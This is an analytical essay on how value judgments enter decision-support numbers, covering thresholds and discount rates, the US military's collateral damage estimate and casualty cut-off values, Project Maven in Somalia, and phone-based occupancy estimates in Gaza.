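# Value judgments inside the numbers of decision support systems

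## How a value judgment becomes a number in an estimate

A decision support system is a procedure, model or program that produces estimates or recommendations for a decision-maker. Governments use such systems to compare flood defences, hospitals to select patients for further tests, armed forces to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill, and courts to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Defining uncertainty*, a paper on handling uncertainty in model-based decision support, counts policy analysis, risk assessment and integrated assessment (the joint modelling of, for example, climate and economy) as decision support. The systems range from simple spreadsheets to machine-learning models, and most produce a number, such as expected deaths, cost per year of healthy life, net benefit in pounds or a risk score.

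The number depends partly on evidence and partly on someone's decisions about whose harm counts, how much it counts, and how much of it is acceptable. Those decisions may be sensible and are often unavoidable. But the person who approves the result may see only the number, which looks much the same whether it came from a census or an opinion.

### From data to recommendation

*Probability bound analysis* (2020), a methods paper in health economics, divides a decision problem into seven parts: the options, the outcomes that matter, a model that links options to outcomes, the model's parameters, a description of each parameter's uncertainty, a value function that combines the outcomes into one score, and a rule for choosing among the scores. In use, these parts form a chain. For example, a clinic that checks patients for cancer might use a model that statisticians have fitted to past patients'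 records. The model estimates a new patient's chance of cancer, say 8%, and the clinic compares this estimate with a threshold, the value at which the recommendation changes. If the threshold is 6%, the recommendation is to refer the patient, and a doctor decides whether to follow it.

The doctor has an overseer, meaning whoever must approve, audit or answer for decisions that rely on the system. In the clinic this might be a hospital board or a health minister; in other settings it is a commander, a court, a legislature or the company that develops the software. Overseers usually get involved after someone else has set the value function and the threshold.

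In principle, an estimate can be separated from the decision it informs. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of a free machine-learning library, separates the statistical problem (what is the chance of rain tomorrow?) from the decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). *Toward a Metaphysics of Learning Analytics* (2026) draws a similar line for software that tracks how students learn. The paper defends an arrangement in which the software produces descriptive findings and a teacher or administrator then judges them. In what it calls "norm-embedded" systems, the designers build a definition of desirable learning into the collection and analysis of the data, so the judgment comes before the findings. A teacher can still disagree with the output of such a system, but that output already includes a judgment about what good learning is.

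### Facts, values and mixtures

The number of people living on a street is a factual input. The planner's figure may be wrong, but a better count would correct it. A value parameter, such as how much a death counts against a sum of money, is an input whose setting depends at least partly on what matters and how much, not only on evidence. A rough test for a value parameter is whether two people who agree on every relevant fact could still reasonably enter different figures.

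A single calculation often combines evidence and value judgments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes how economists assess air pollution. They start with the measured relation between the concentration of particles in the air and premature deaths, then estimate the value people place on those risks, commonly from what people would pay to reduce them. Surveys and wage data can provide evidence of what people would pay, but whether willingness to pay *should* set the value of a life is a value judgment that such evidence cannot settle.

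A value judgment is harder to spot when a single input mixes it with evidence. Suppose surveyors report that between 200 and 300 people live behind a river bank, and a planner enters 300 "to be conservative". The range is evidence, but choosing the top of it expresses a view that an undercount would be worse than an overcount. An official more worried about the budget could enter 200 and also call that conservative. *The What-If Tool* (2019), a paper on an interactive program for examining machine-learning models, states directly that users decide how conservative a system should be when they set how heavily to weigh one kind of error against the other.

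Philosophers dispute whether even the factual side is free of value judgments. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that technical choices in building a model already promote properties its builders value, such as economical use of resources. The distinction between facts and values remains useful even if this is right, because "how many people live here?" and "how much does a death count?" need different kinds of answers, usually from different people.

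### Where values enter

Seven points in the calculation recur across very different systems:

- What the analyst counts: deaths alone, or also injuries, lost homes and distress.
- What the analyst leaves out: people beyond a border, indirect harm, or anything after a certain date. In 2018 HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, limited its net present value calculations to 125 years.
- The common unit: pounds, deaths or years of healthy life, into which everything else has to convert.
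- The weights: whether a loss to one person adds as much to the total as the same loss to another.
- The discount rate: the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits shrink.
- The treatment of uncertainty: whether the analyst enters the average, the worst plausible case or something between them.
- The threshold: how high the estimate must be before the recommendation changes or a more senior person has to approve.

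### Two flood plans

A choice can commit someone to a value that nobody wrote down. In a hypothetical case, a minister can afford only one of two flood defences. Plan A saves 10 lives and costs £80m, while Plan B saves 4 lives and costs £20m.

A costs £8m per life saved and B costs £5m, but the minister is choosing between the plans and so needs to compare them directly. A saves 6 more lives than B and costs £60m more, or £10m for each additional life. If only lives and money matter, choosing A makes sense only if a life is worth at least £10m. Choosing B makes sense if a life is worth between £5m and £10m, and building nothing makes sense if it is worth less than £5m. Each choice therefore has an implied exchange rate, the trade-off between two goods that a choice or setting commits its user to.

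A program can compare the same plans by multiplying the lives each saves by a money value and subtracting the cost. At £12m per life, A has a net benefit of £40m and B has £28m, so the program recommends A. At £8m per life, A has a net benefit of zero and B has £12m, so it recommends B. Analysts call the point where the recommendation changes, here £10m per life, the switching value. The estimates of flooding, drowning and construction cost are identical in both runs. A minister who receives a page showing only "A: £40m, B: £28m" cannot tell from it that the recommendation depends on the £12m figure.

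Many people object that no exchange rate between lives and money is legitimate. The calculation can't settle that moral question, because it shows only which choices are consistent with which rates. It also doesn't show what the minister thinks. If A also protects a railway, or B floods a cemetery, the £10m partly reflects things the calculation left out. An implied exchange rate depends on both the choice and the description of what was at stake, so a critic who attributes the rate to someone has to defend that description too.

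### When to act on a forecast

Many systems give a probability, and somebody must decide how high it has to be before anyone acts. This threshold follows from C_FN, the harm of a false negative (a missed case), and C_FP, the harm of a false positive (a false alarm). Suppose correct decisions do no harm and the event has probability p.

If we act, we pay C_FP whenever the event was not coming, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If we do not act, we pay C_FN whenever it was, so the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

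(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the rule in this form and traces it to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). An earlier medical version, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived probabilities at which to test or treat a patient from the risks and benefits of doing so. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Elkan points out that the costs need not be money. It can be right to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

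So a threshold is a value parameter in the form of a probability. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95, the harm that remains when doctors do catch it at 15, and the harm of an unnecessary operation at 5. Catching a cancer therefore gains 80, which is 16 times the harm of a false alarm, and the threshold comes out at 1/17, or about 6%. On the same data, the threshold that produced the fewest errors of any kind was 31%. Their sensitivity and specificity figures, applied to 1,000 women of whom 410 have cancer (the proportion in their data), give roughly the following:

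| Threshold | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 |

A 31% threshold produces far fewer errors than a 6% threshold, but it misses about 41 more cancers. In theory, the best threshold would be 50% if both kinds of error were equally bad, but that holds only when the model's probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly, which they rarely do in real samples. Wynants and colleagues list the belief that a statistician can compute the best threshold from the data as one of their three myths, and the table illustrates why. Their 16:1 ratio also contains a value judgment. The harms are percentages of patients who suffer death or severe illness, so a death counts the same as a serious surgical complication. Someone who thinks death is much worse would probably arrive at a higher ratio and a lower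 threshold.

Ranking models by accuracy, the share of cases they get right, weights false positives and false negatives equally, at a ratio of 1:1. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which is devoted to fairness and accountability. They note that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Few researchers who report accuracy probably meant to endorse that judgment.

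The formula can also be run backwards to find the ratio that a threshold implies. In 2015 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales, lowered the risk at which most patients should get an urgent cancer referral from 5% to 3%. By the formula, this raised the implied harm of a missed cancer from 19 times that of an unnecessary referral to about 32 times. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) reports that the change was based on clinical consensus, which weighed earlier diagnosis against an overburdened health service and needless anxiety. The ratios are rough because the 3% is an average over everyone with a given symptom, and some of them have a much lower risk than others.

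### Weighing the future

When costs and benefits fall in different years, analysts convert them to a present value:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate. A benefit of £100m in 30 years has a present value of £35.6m at 3.5%, £41.2m at 3%, and £64.0m at 1.5%.

These are all rates that the British government has used. Its manual for appraising public projects, the Green Book, long set the standard rate at 3.5%, with 1.5% for health. In November 2026 the University of York (2026) reported that ministers had cut the headline rate to 3%, after a review by two economists. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out how the old figure arose:

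r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

The terms g, the expected growth in consumption per person, and L, an allowance for catastrophe, are forecasts. The term μ describes how quickly an extra pound matters less as people get richer, and is partly evidence and partly a view about inequality. The rate of pure time preference, δ, discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, wants δ set to zero, arguing that any higher value favours the living over later generations and is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom acknowledge that position but keep 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion. Under the old settings, a δ of zero would alone have lowered the rate to 3% and added about £5.6m to the present value of that £100m.

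They also recommend that the Green Book stop asking analysts to test other discount rates. In their view, present value should be a single number that reflects the Treasury's best view of social welfare, and analysts should separately report the undiscounted benefits of projects that affect later generations so that people can discuss fairness openly. This has some merit, because a single official rate stops departments from choosing a convenient one. But it also means that an overseer who reads only the present value accepts the Treasury's choice of δ without seeing that there was a choice to make.

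### What "hidden" can mean

Many people who rely on results that use the Treasury's discount rate could not say what the rate is, even though the Treasury does not hide it. A setting can be "hidden" in several ways. The most obvious is secrecy, where an agency classifies the setting or a company treats it as proprietary, and refuses to disclose it to an overseer who asks.

A setting may also be public but go unread. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) lists a 15-page summary, a 19-page official response and 245 pages of technical annexes among the documents on the discount rate review. Anyone can download these documents, but a minister with a decision due this week probably won't read them.

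Software defaults also supply values when nobody chooses them. scikit-learn's standard prediction command labels a case positive when its probability exceeds 0.5, although the library's manual describes this rule as far from ideal for most uses. The What-If Tool uses a cost ratio of 1.0 unless the user enters another. scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, a worked example on diabetes tests, tunes the threshold to give equal importance to accuracy among the positive cases and accuracy among the negative ones, which moves it from 0.5 to about 0.32 on average. The fitted model stays the same, but some patients get a different label. Discount rates can also be built in. *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives*, an add-on for the statistics language R, supplies the official schedule as a table. It labels each version so that users can check which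 one is in force, but the calculation runs whether or not they check.

Finally, a value judgment can be visible and still be mistaken for a technical matter. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), a review of models that link the economy and the climate, lists both the discount rate and climate sensitivity (the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide) as parameters whose exact values are unknown. That description fits climate sensitivity, and it is reasonable for the growth forecast inside the discount rate. But the discount rate also includes δ, and better measurements of the climate or the economy will not settle how much the wellbeing of people born in 2100 should count.

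## The United States military's collateral damage estimate

Before many air and artillery strikes, US military analysts estimate how many civilians near the target the strike would kill or injure. The estimate helps determine which commander may approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, described the method in an instruction titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). "Collateral damage" is the military's term for unintended harm to civilians and their property. A classified successor, CJCSI 3160.01C, has replaced the instruction, so parts of the current method may differ.

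The estimate supports a legal judgment. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as quoted in Defense Daily's history of the American system, prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule, which lawyers call proportionality, sets no numerical limit. The estimate covers only the harm to civilians, which a commander has to weigh against the value of hitting the target even though the two have no common unit.

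### Five levels of analysis

The instruction reduces the method to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or the same weapon used differently, spare them and still achieve the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Is that harm excessive, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

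Analysts work through these questions in five levels. At level 1 they draw a hazard area around the target, large enough for nearly any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they stop. If they find any, it is "high" and they go on to the next level, where they make more specific assumptions about the weapon and can usually draw a smaller hazard area. They repeat this test at levels 2 to 4 with increasing restrictions on how the attacker may use the weapon.

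Only level 5 estimates the number of casualties. A strike reaches it when the earlier levels cannot produce a "low" estimate, when the target also serves civilians, or when the enemy may be using people there as human shields.

The restrictions protect civilians but may make the mission more likely to fail or put the aircrew in more danger. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a way to balance these risks against the risk of collateral damage. The casualty calculation does not include how much of one risk is worth accepting to reduce the other, so the commander has to decide.

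### From floor space to casualties

The level 5 formula is short:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet / 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The analyst calculates the affected area from a building's size, its number of floors and the share of it inside the hazard area. Regional commands supply tables of population density, measured in people per 1,000 square feet, for different kinds of building, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. Broadly, it is 1.0 for people outdoors and in the buildings nearest the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings that only the outer part of the hazard area touches.

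After adding up the expected civilian casualties in the affected buildings and any known human shields, the analyst rounds up to the next whole number and finally compares this total with the "non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value" (NCV). An estimate at or below the NCV makes the strike "5 low". An estimate above it makes the strike "5 high", which requires approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated that power. The president or the defense secretary sets the NCV in the rules for each operation, and if they don't, a regional commander may.

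Suppose a strike would affect 3,000 square feet of housing with 4 people per 1,000 square feet, or 12 people in all. The estimate is 3 casualties if the factor is 0.25 and 12 if it is 1.0. The label then depends on the NCV:

| NCV | Factor 0.25 (3 casualties) | Factor 1.0 (12 casualties) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High |
| 5 | Low | High |
| 30 | Low | Low |

In the row for an NCV of 5, changing the casualty factor alone changes the label. This factor is mostly a factual claim about the share of people in an affected building who will be hurt, so a study of past strikes could in principle correct it. The switching value is 5/12, or about 0.42. But the instruction allows no setting between 0.25 and 1.0, so an analyst who thought half of the occupants would be hurt could not enter that estimate.

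In the column for a factor of 0.25, the same strike is high with an NCV of 0 and low with an NCV of 5. The label changes only because the person who set the NCV was willing to let a commander accept more casualties without asking. So "low" does not mean few casualties, and with an NCV of 30, a strike with an estimate of 12 gets the label "5 low".

The time of the strike can also change the label. If the building holds 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 1 at night, the estimates at a factor of 1.0 are 12 by day and 3 at night. With an NCV of 5, the analyst can label the strike low and add the restriction "Night attack only". The NCV is probably most useful in cases like this, because it gives planners a reason to look for the less harmful option.

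The summary line at the end of the analysis has spaces for the level, the label and the casualty estimate, but not for the casualty factor or the population density. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to note their assumptions when they brief the commander, so how much the commander learns about the inputs depends largely on that briefing.

### What the estimate counts and leaves out

The estimate involves several value judgments before anyone compares the total with an NCV. At levels 1 to 3, the hazard area ends where a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Weapons tests can show how the risk falls with distance, but choosing 10% as the cut-off is a value judgment. Twenty people who each had a 9% chance of a serious wound would all be outside the hazard area, though about two of them would probably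 be hurt. The military rounds its distances up, so the real risk at the boundary may be lower. A 1% cut-off would bring more civilians into the analysis but also delay or prevent more strikes.

The method omits people whose presence the analyst cannot predict, such as pedestrians and the occupants of passing cars. It also omits secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition, and assumes that weapons work as designed. It makes these choices because the analyst has no reliable figures to enter. But leaving a harm out has the same effect on the total as entering zero, which is almost certainly too low for a busy street.

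The Joint Chiefs of Staff also forbid analysts to use the method for live-fire training, because its assumptions "accept a greater level of risk than acceptable for training". They attribute the difference to wartime objectives, which could justify it. But the people at risk around a target are also mostly foreign civilians, while those around a training range are mostly the military's own personnel and neighbours.

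Other choices raise the estimate. The density tables use standard maximum figures for each activity. Analysts must count any building that is not clearly uninhabitable, and they treat human shields as protected civilians when they don't know whether those people are there willingly. Rounding up matters most when the NCV is zero, because a calculated 0.1 casualties becomes 1 and the strike is rated high. Analysts can also base the hazard area on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and the weakest may give a higher total. The Joint Chiefs call the method conservative. That may be right for buildings and their usual occupants, but the omissions lower the estimate, and the method alone cannot show which effect is larger.

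The worksheet has a single entry for casualties, which combines deaths and injuries, so losing a leg counts as much as dying. Officers and journalists nevertheless often describe the NCV as the number of people a strike may kill.

Perhaps the formula's most important limit is that it assumes the target is legitimate and counts only the people around it. According to a footnote citing feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If analysts mistake a family's car for one carrying fighters, the estimate does not include the family.

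The instruction warns commanders not to regard the values as ground truth or an exact science, and it tells analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". But the procedure compares this rough estimate with an exact whole-number threshold, so a difference of one casualty can move the decision from an officer in the field to Washington.

### How the cut-off value rose, fell and disappeared

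Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a drone operations cell in 2001, traces the NCV to the first day of the war in Afghanistan. As he told Defense Daily, his team believed it had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Some months later, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on casualty limits in advance. Gersten says the main purpose was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and others who questioned their decisions.

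With a limit of six, the lawyer in that case would have had an answer, since there were only four people, but the limit would not have determined whether they were civilians. Someone has to classify the people near a target before comparing expected civilian casualties with the NCV, and a high NCV makes a mistake in that classification less likely to affect approval.

The values are normally classified, so the public record relies on leaks, a declassified investigation and unnamed officials. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* gives the following figures:

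| Operation | Reported NCV |
|---|---|
| Iraq, after the 2003 invasion | 30 |
| Iraq, around 2010 or later | 6 |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | as low as 1 |
| Campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), at first | 0 |
| Iraq, later in the ISIS campaign | 5 |

Zero is the best documented of these values. A Pentagon investigation of an airstrike on an ISIS checkpoint at Hatra in Iraq, which probably killed four civilians, stated the limit as "NCV = 0". The later figures are less certain. Defense Daily reports that the value for most targets was zero for much of the Obama administration, until officials relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News heard of an NCV of 5 in Iraq while Obama was still in office, and of a special operations soldier who said his team could shoot if the number was under ten. These accounts may all be correct, because different missions in the same war could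 have different NCVs.

The NCV for Iraq, the number of civilian casualties a commander could accept without seeking approval, fell from 30 in 2003 to zero during the ISIS campaign, though Iraqi civilians were just as vulnerable to explosions. BuzzFeed News links the low NCV for Afghanistan to fear of a political backlash, so an NCV may partly reflect how much officials expect civilian deaths to damage their own war effort. The drop in Iraq therefore does not necessarily mean that officials had come to value Iraqi lives more.

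The values also varied with the target. Gersten recalls an NCV of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. The NCV determines who can approve a strike, not whether it may go ahead, so these values are not an exchange rate in which bin Laden was "worth" 30 civilians. A commander can reject a strike with an estimate of 2, and a president can approve one with an estimate of 40. Comparing the estimate with the NCV also doesn't settle whether a strike is proportionate, because the comparison leaves out what the strike would achieve. Three casualties could be excessive if the target were a single unimportant sentry. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that no legal table equates a tank or a command post with a number of civilian casualties.

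In 2018 the Pentagon removed the NCV from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had found the values neither effective nor useful. The change attracted little public attention.

### Restraint or permission

Some people who work to reduce civilian deaths regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that an NCV forces officials to discuss how many casualties are acceptable before entering a conflict. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said it makes commanders think about people they see only from the air. He also cited strong evidence that a lower NCV leads to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but commanders who are given a low NCV are probably also given other instructions to be careful, so the lower number may not explain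 all of the improvement.

A limit can also become a permission. The soldier who said that his team could shoot if the number was under ten appears to have treated it as one. Gersten says the limit was originally meant to allow strikes that lawyers might otherwise have stopped. He also says that in 2015 and 2016 he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to request an NCV of 15, which was above the limit, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If approval is automatic, requiring it adds little scrutiny. But this is one officer's memory, and officers may have asked only when they expected approval.

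David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, objected to the zero in particular. He argued that it went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Testing this would require estimating how many people ISIS killed in the extra time and how many civilians the stricter rule saved. A former official told BuzzFeed News that when a president publicly promises not to strike if civilians are present, fighters have a reason to keep civilians close.

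Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who later worked for the Dutch group PAX, argued that a limit on predicted deaths accomplishes little if nobody can trust the prediction. He preferred a broader programme of training, casualty tracking, investigation and payments to victims. A limit and such a programme seem compatible, since investigations could improve the estimates the limit applies to.

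Even with the NCV abolished, someone still decides how much expected harm is tolerable and who has the authority to accept it. When the value was written down, a member of Congress with the right clearance could ask why it was 5 and not 0. Now an overseer has to infer the standard from a long series of individual approvals.

### How accurate the estimates are

Nobody has published a systematic comparison of the estimates with what happened after the strikes, though a 2010 study for the Joint Staff called for one. A 2018 follow-up study, quoted in Defense Daily, found that the formal process had "never been calibrated with real world data". Parts of the method do have an empirical basis, because the Joint Chiefs draw on weapons tests, physics models and observations from combat. But even with a good blast model, the casualty estimate can be wrong if it assumes the wrong number of people in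 the building.

The Pentagon responded that so many factors affect civilian casualties that statistics on a single estimation tool would generally be impractical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote both studies, strongly disagreed and said that researchers do observe differences between predicted and actual harm. He and his co-author pointed out that calibration could help both sides of the argument, because it might show that the method overestimates casualties in some situations and so rules out strikes unnecessarily. Garlasco added that the military had stopped on-the-ground investigations in 2015, and that his own team had used old census figures for Iraq in 2003.

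The best-known failure is a strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017. American aircraft bombed a building to kill two snipers, and more than 100 civilians died. The Pentagon concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had planted. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that the building was full of people. Planners made no informal estimate just before the attack, because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops nearby and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were there. The case therefore provides little evidence about the formula's accuracy, but it shows how much can depend on the inputs and on secondary explosions, which the 2015 method omits.

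The Pentagon acknowledges that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The total excludes people who died in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and three incidents in Yemen account for all of it. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the official figures with the group's own records. For the attack on the port of Ras Isa, the official count is 80 and Airwars' minimum is 84, but Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths over the whole seven-week campaign. Both sets of figures were compiled after the strikes, so without the estimates that commanders saw beforehand, nobody outside the military can tell whether the predictions were accurate.

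Even with those estimates, a researcher would have to decide which count to trust. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American actions since 2007 at between 91 and 167, while US forces confirm 5. Disagreement about who was a civilian can explain part of such a gap. The Intercept (2020) reports that experts worry looser targeting standards lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If the forecast and the official count rely on the same assumption about who is a civilian, they can match even when both are wrong.

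### Fewer staff and an AI assistant

The people best placed to check the estimates lost much of their capacity in 2025. The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, called for real-time maps of where civilians were and more analysis of risks before attacks. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023. Citing an unreleased Pentagon document, Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

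A database of that kind could have supplied half of the comparison Lewis wanted. The assistant may help nine people get through more cases, but an assessment of civilian harm also needs a standard of evidence that settles, for instance, how much weight to give a relative's testimony and whether to count an unidentified man as a fighter. If the assistant applies such a standard, someone has chosen it, perhaps by default, and an overseer would need to know what it is. Officials also told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

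In the same period, the Trump administration lowered the level of authority required to use lethal force and widened the categories of target, according to more than a dozen current and former officials cited by Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Like a higher NCV, these changes let officers approve more without asking anyone above them. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the civilian protection programme against the advice of senior officers. By the end of August 2026, the Pentagon was considering partially restoring it, according to Bowman and Fadel (2026) in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*.

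### Maven and the Somalia study

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting, became an established part of the military while the protection staff shrank. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes its two main parts: computer-vision models for detecting people, vehicles and other objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines drone, radar, satellite and other data on one display. In 2026 the deputy defense secretary wrote that the platform would become a "program of record", which secures its place across the military.

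These functions mostly come before the casualty formula. They help to identify targets and establish who usually moves around them, so they affect the first two of the Joint Chiefs' five questions. Errors at this stage can carry through to the estimate. If a model misclassifies a farmer's car as a fighter's, the formula cannot catch the error, and if a model fails to detect people in a courtyard, the population estimate could be too low. A detection model also needs a confidence threshold for marking an object, just as the cancer model needs a threshold for referral.

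In an early use of Maven, during the 2019 raid in Syria on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the system detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

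Shabibi also tried to find out whether Maven had changed the overall level of civilian harm. The study, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, compares Airwars' records for Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the findings, gives the counts. The deaths per strike follow from them:

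| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than before. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so of the 54 additional deaths. Both parts matter for judging Maven because one of its aims was to find more targets faster, and a system that does this could increase total civilian deaths even if it made each strike safer.

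The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either part, because it has no control group and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. The Pentagon dropped the NCV in 2018, during the second period, though it is unclear whether commanders in Somalia had been using one.

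The study's death counts for the two periods add up to at least 104 civilians, more than the minimum of 91 that Airwars' archived page gives for the whole time since 2007. The archived figure covers only incidents with fair sourcing or official confirmation, so the study may have included weaker reports, or Airwars may have revised its records. If the standard of evidence was the same in both periods, the trend could still be informative, but the exact totals may be unreliable.

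Shabibi concludes, more modestly, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reply to advocates who say that AI makes targeting more precise. Palantir told the reporters that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but that general statement is not evidence about Somalia. Civilian deaths might have risen even further without Maven, given how much looser the rules had become. The change from near certainty to a weaker standard may well explain more of the deaths than the software does, and it was a decision about how much risk to Somali civilians the United States would accept.

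## Casualty limits and occupancy estimates in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied armed groups killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded by bombing Gaza, a Palestinian territory of about 2.3 million people. Before striking a building, Israeli officers compared the number of civilians they thought were inside with the number they had permission to endanger. A better count could correct the estimate, which is factual, but the limit is a value judgment. A strike that kills 40 people may result from a bad count, a high limit or both, and the two problems have different remedies.

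Most of what is public comes from two investigations. *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of whom spoke anonymously. The Israeli military denies much of the +972 account. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, but said its methods had always complied with the law.

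### Counting people by their phones

Where American analysts use standard population densities, Israeli intelligence officers routinely relied on the phone network when they had nothing better, 17 soldiers and officials told Kingsley. The military divided the territory into 620 sectors, most the size of a few city blocks, and used mobile tower signals to estimate how many phones were working in each. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

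estimated occupants = prewar residents × (current phone use / prewar phone use)

Suppose 50 people lived in a building before the war, and phone use in its sector has fallen by 80%. The estimated occupancy is then 50 × 0.2, or 10 people. According to +972 Magazine, software did this calculation automatically and sometimes gave a fractional number of people.

Each input can be wrong. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) found what looked like operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data included population figures for all 620 blocks, and these matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis published by Just Security, points out that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after such a census. If analysts used the old figures without updating them,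 they left out every child under ten.

Phone use can also fall when nobody has left. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station then stopped working, so many people could not charge their phones. If half of the phones still in the sector are dead, a reading of 20% means 40% of the residents are still there, and the building holds 20 people instead of 10.

Phone sharing biases the estimate only if it changes, because the model compares phone use with an earlier level in the same place. Before the war, Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions, a little under one for every two people. If four people now share a phone that two used before, the same 80% fall again means 20 people in the building.

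Other errors could make a sector look fuller than it is. Cell tower data can place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood, and people who stay behind may use their phones more than they did in peacetime.

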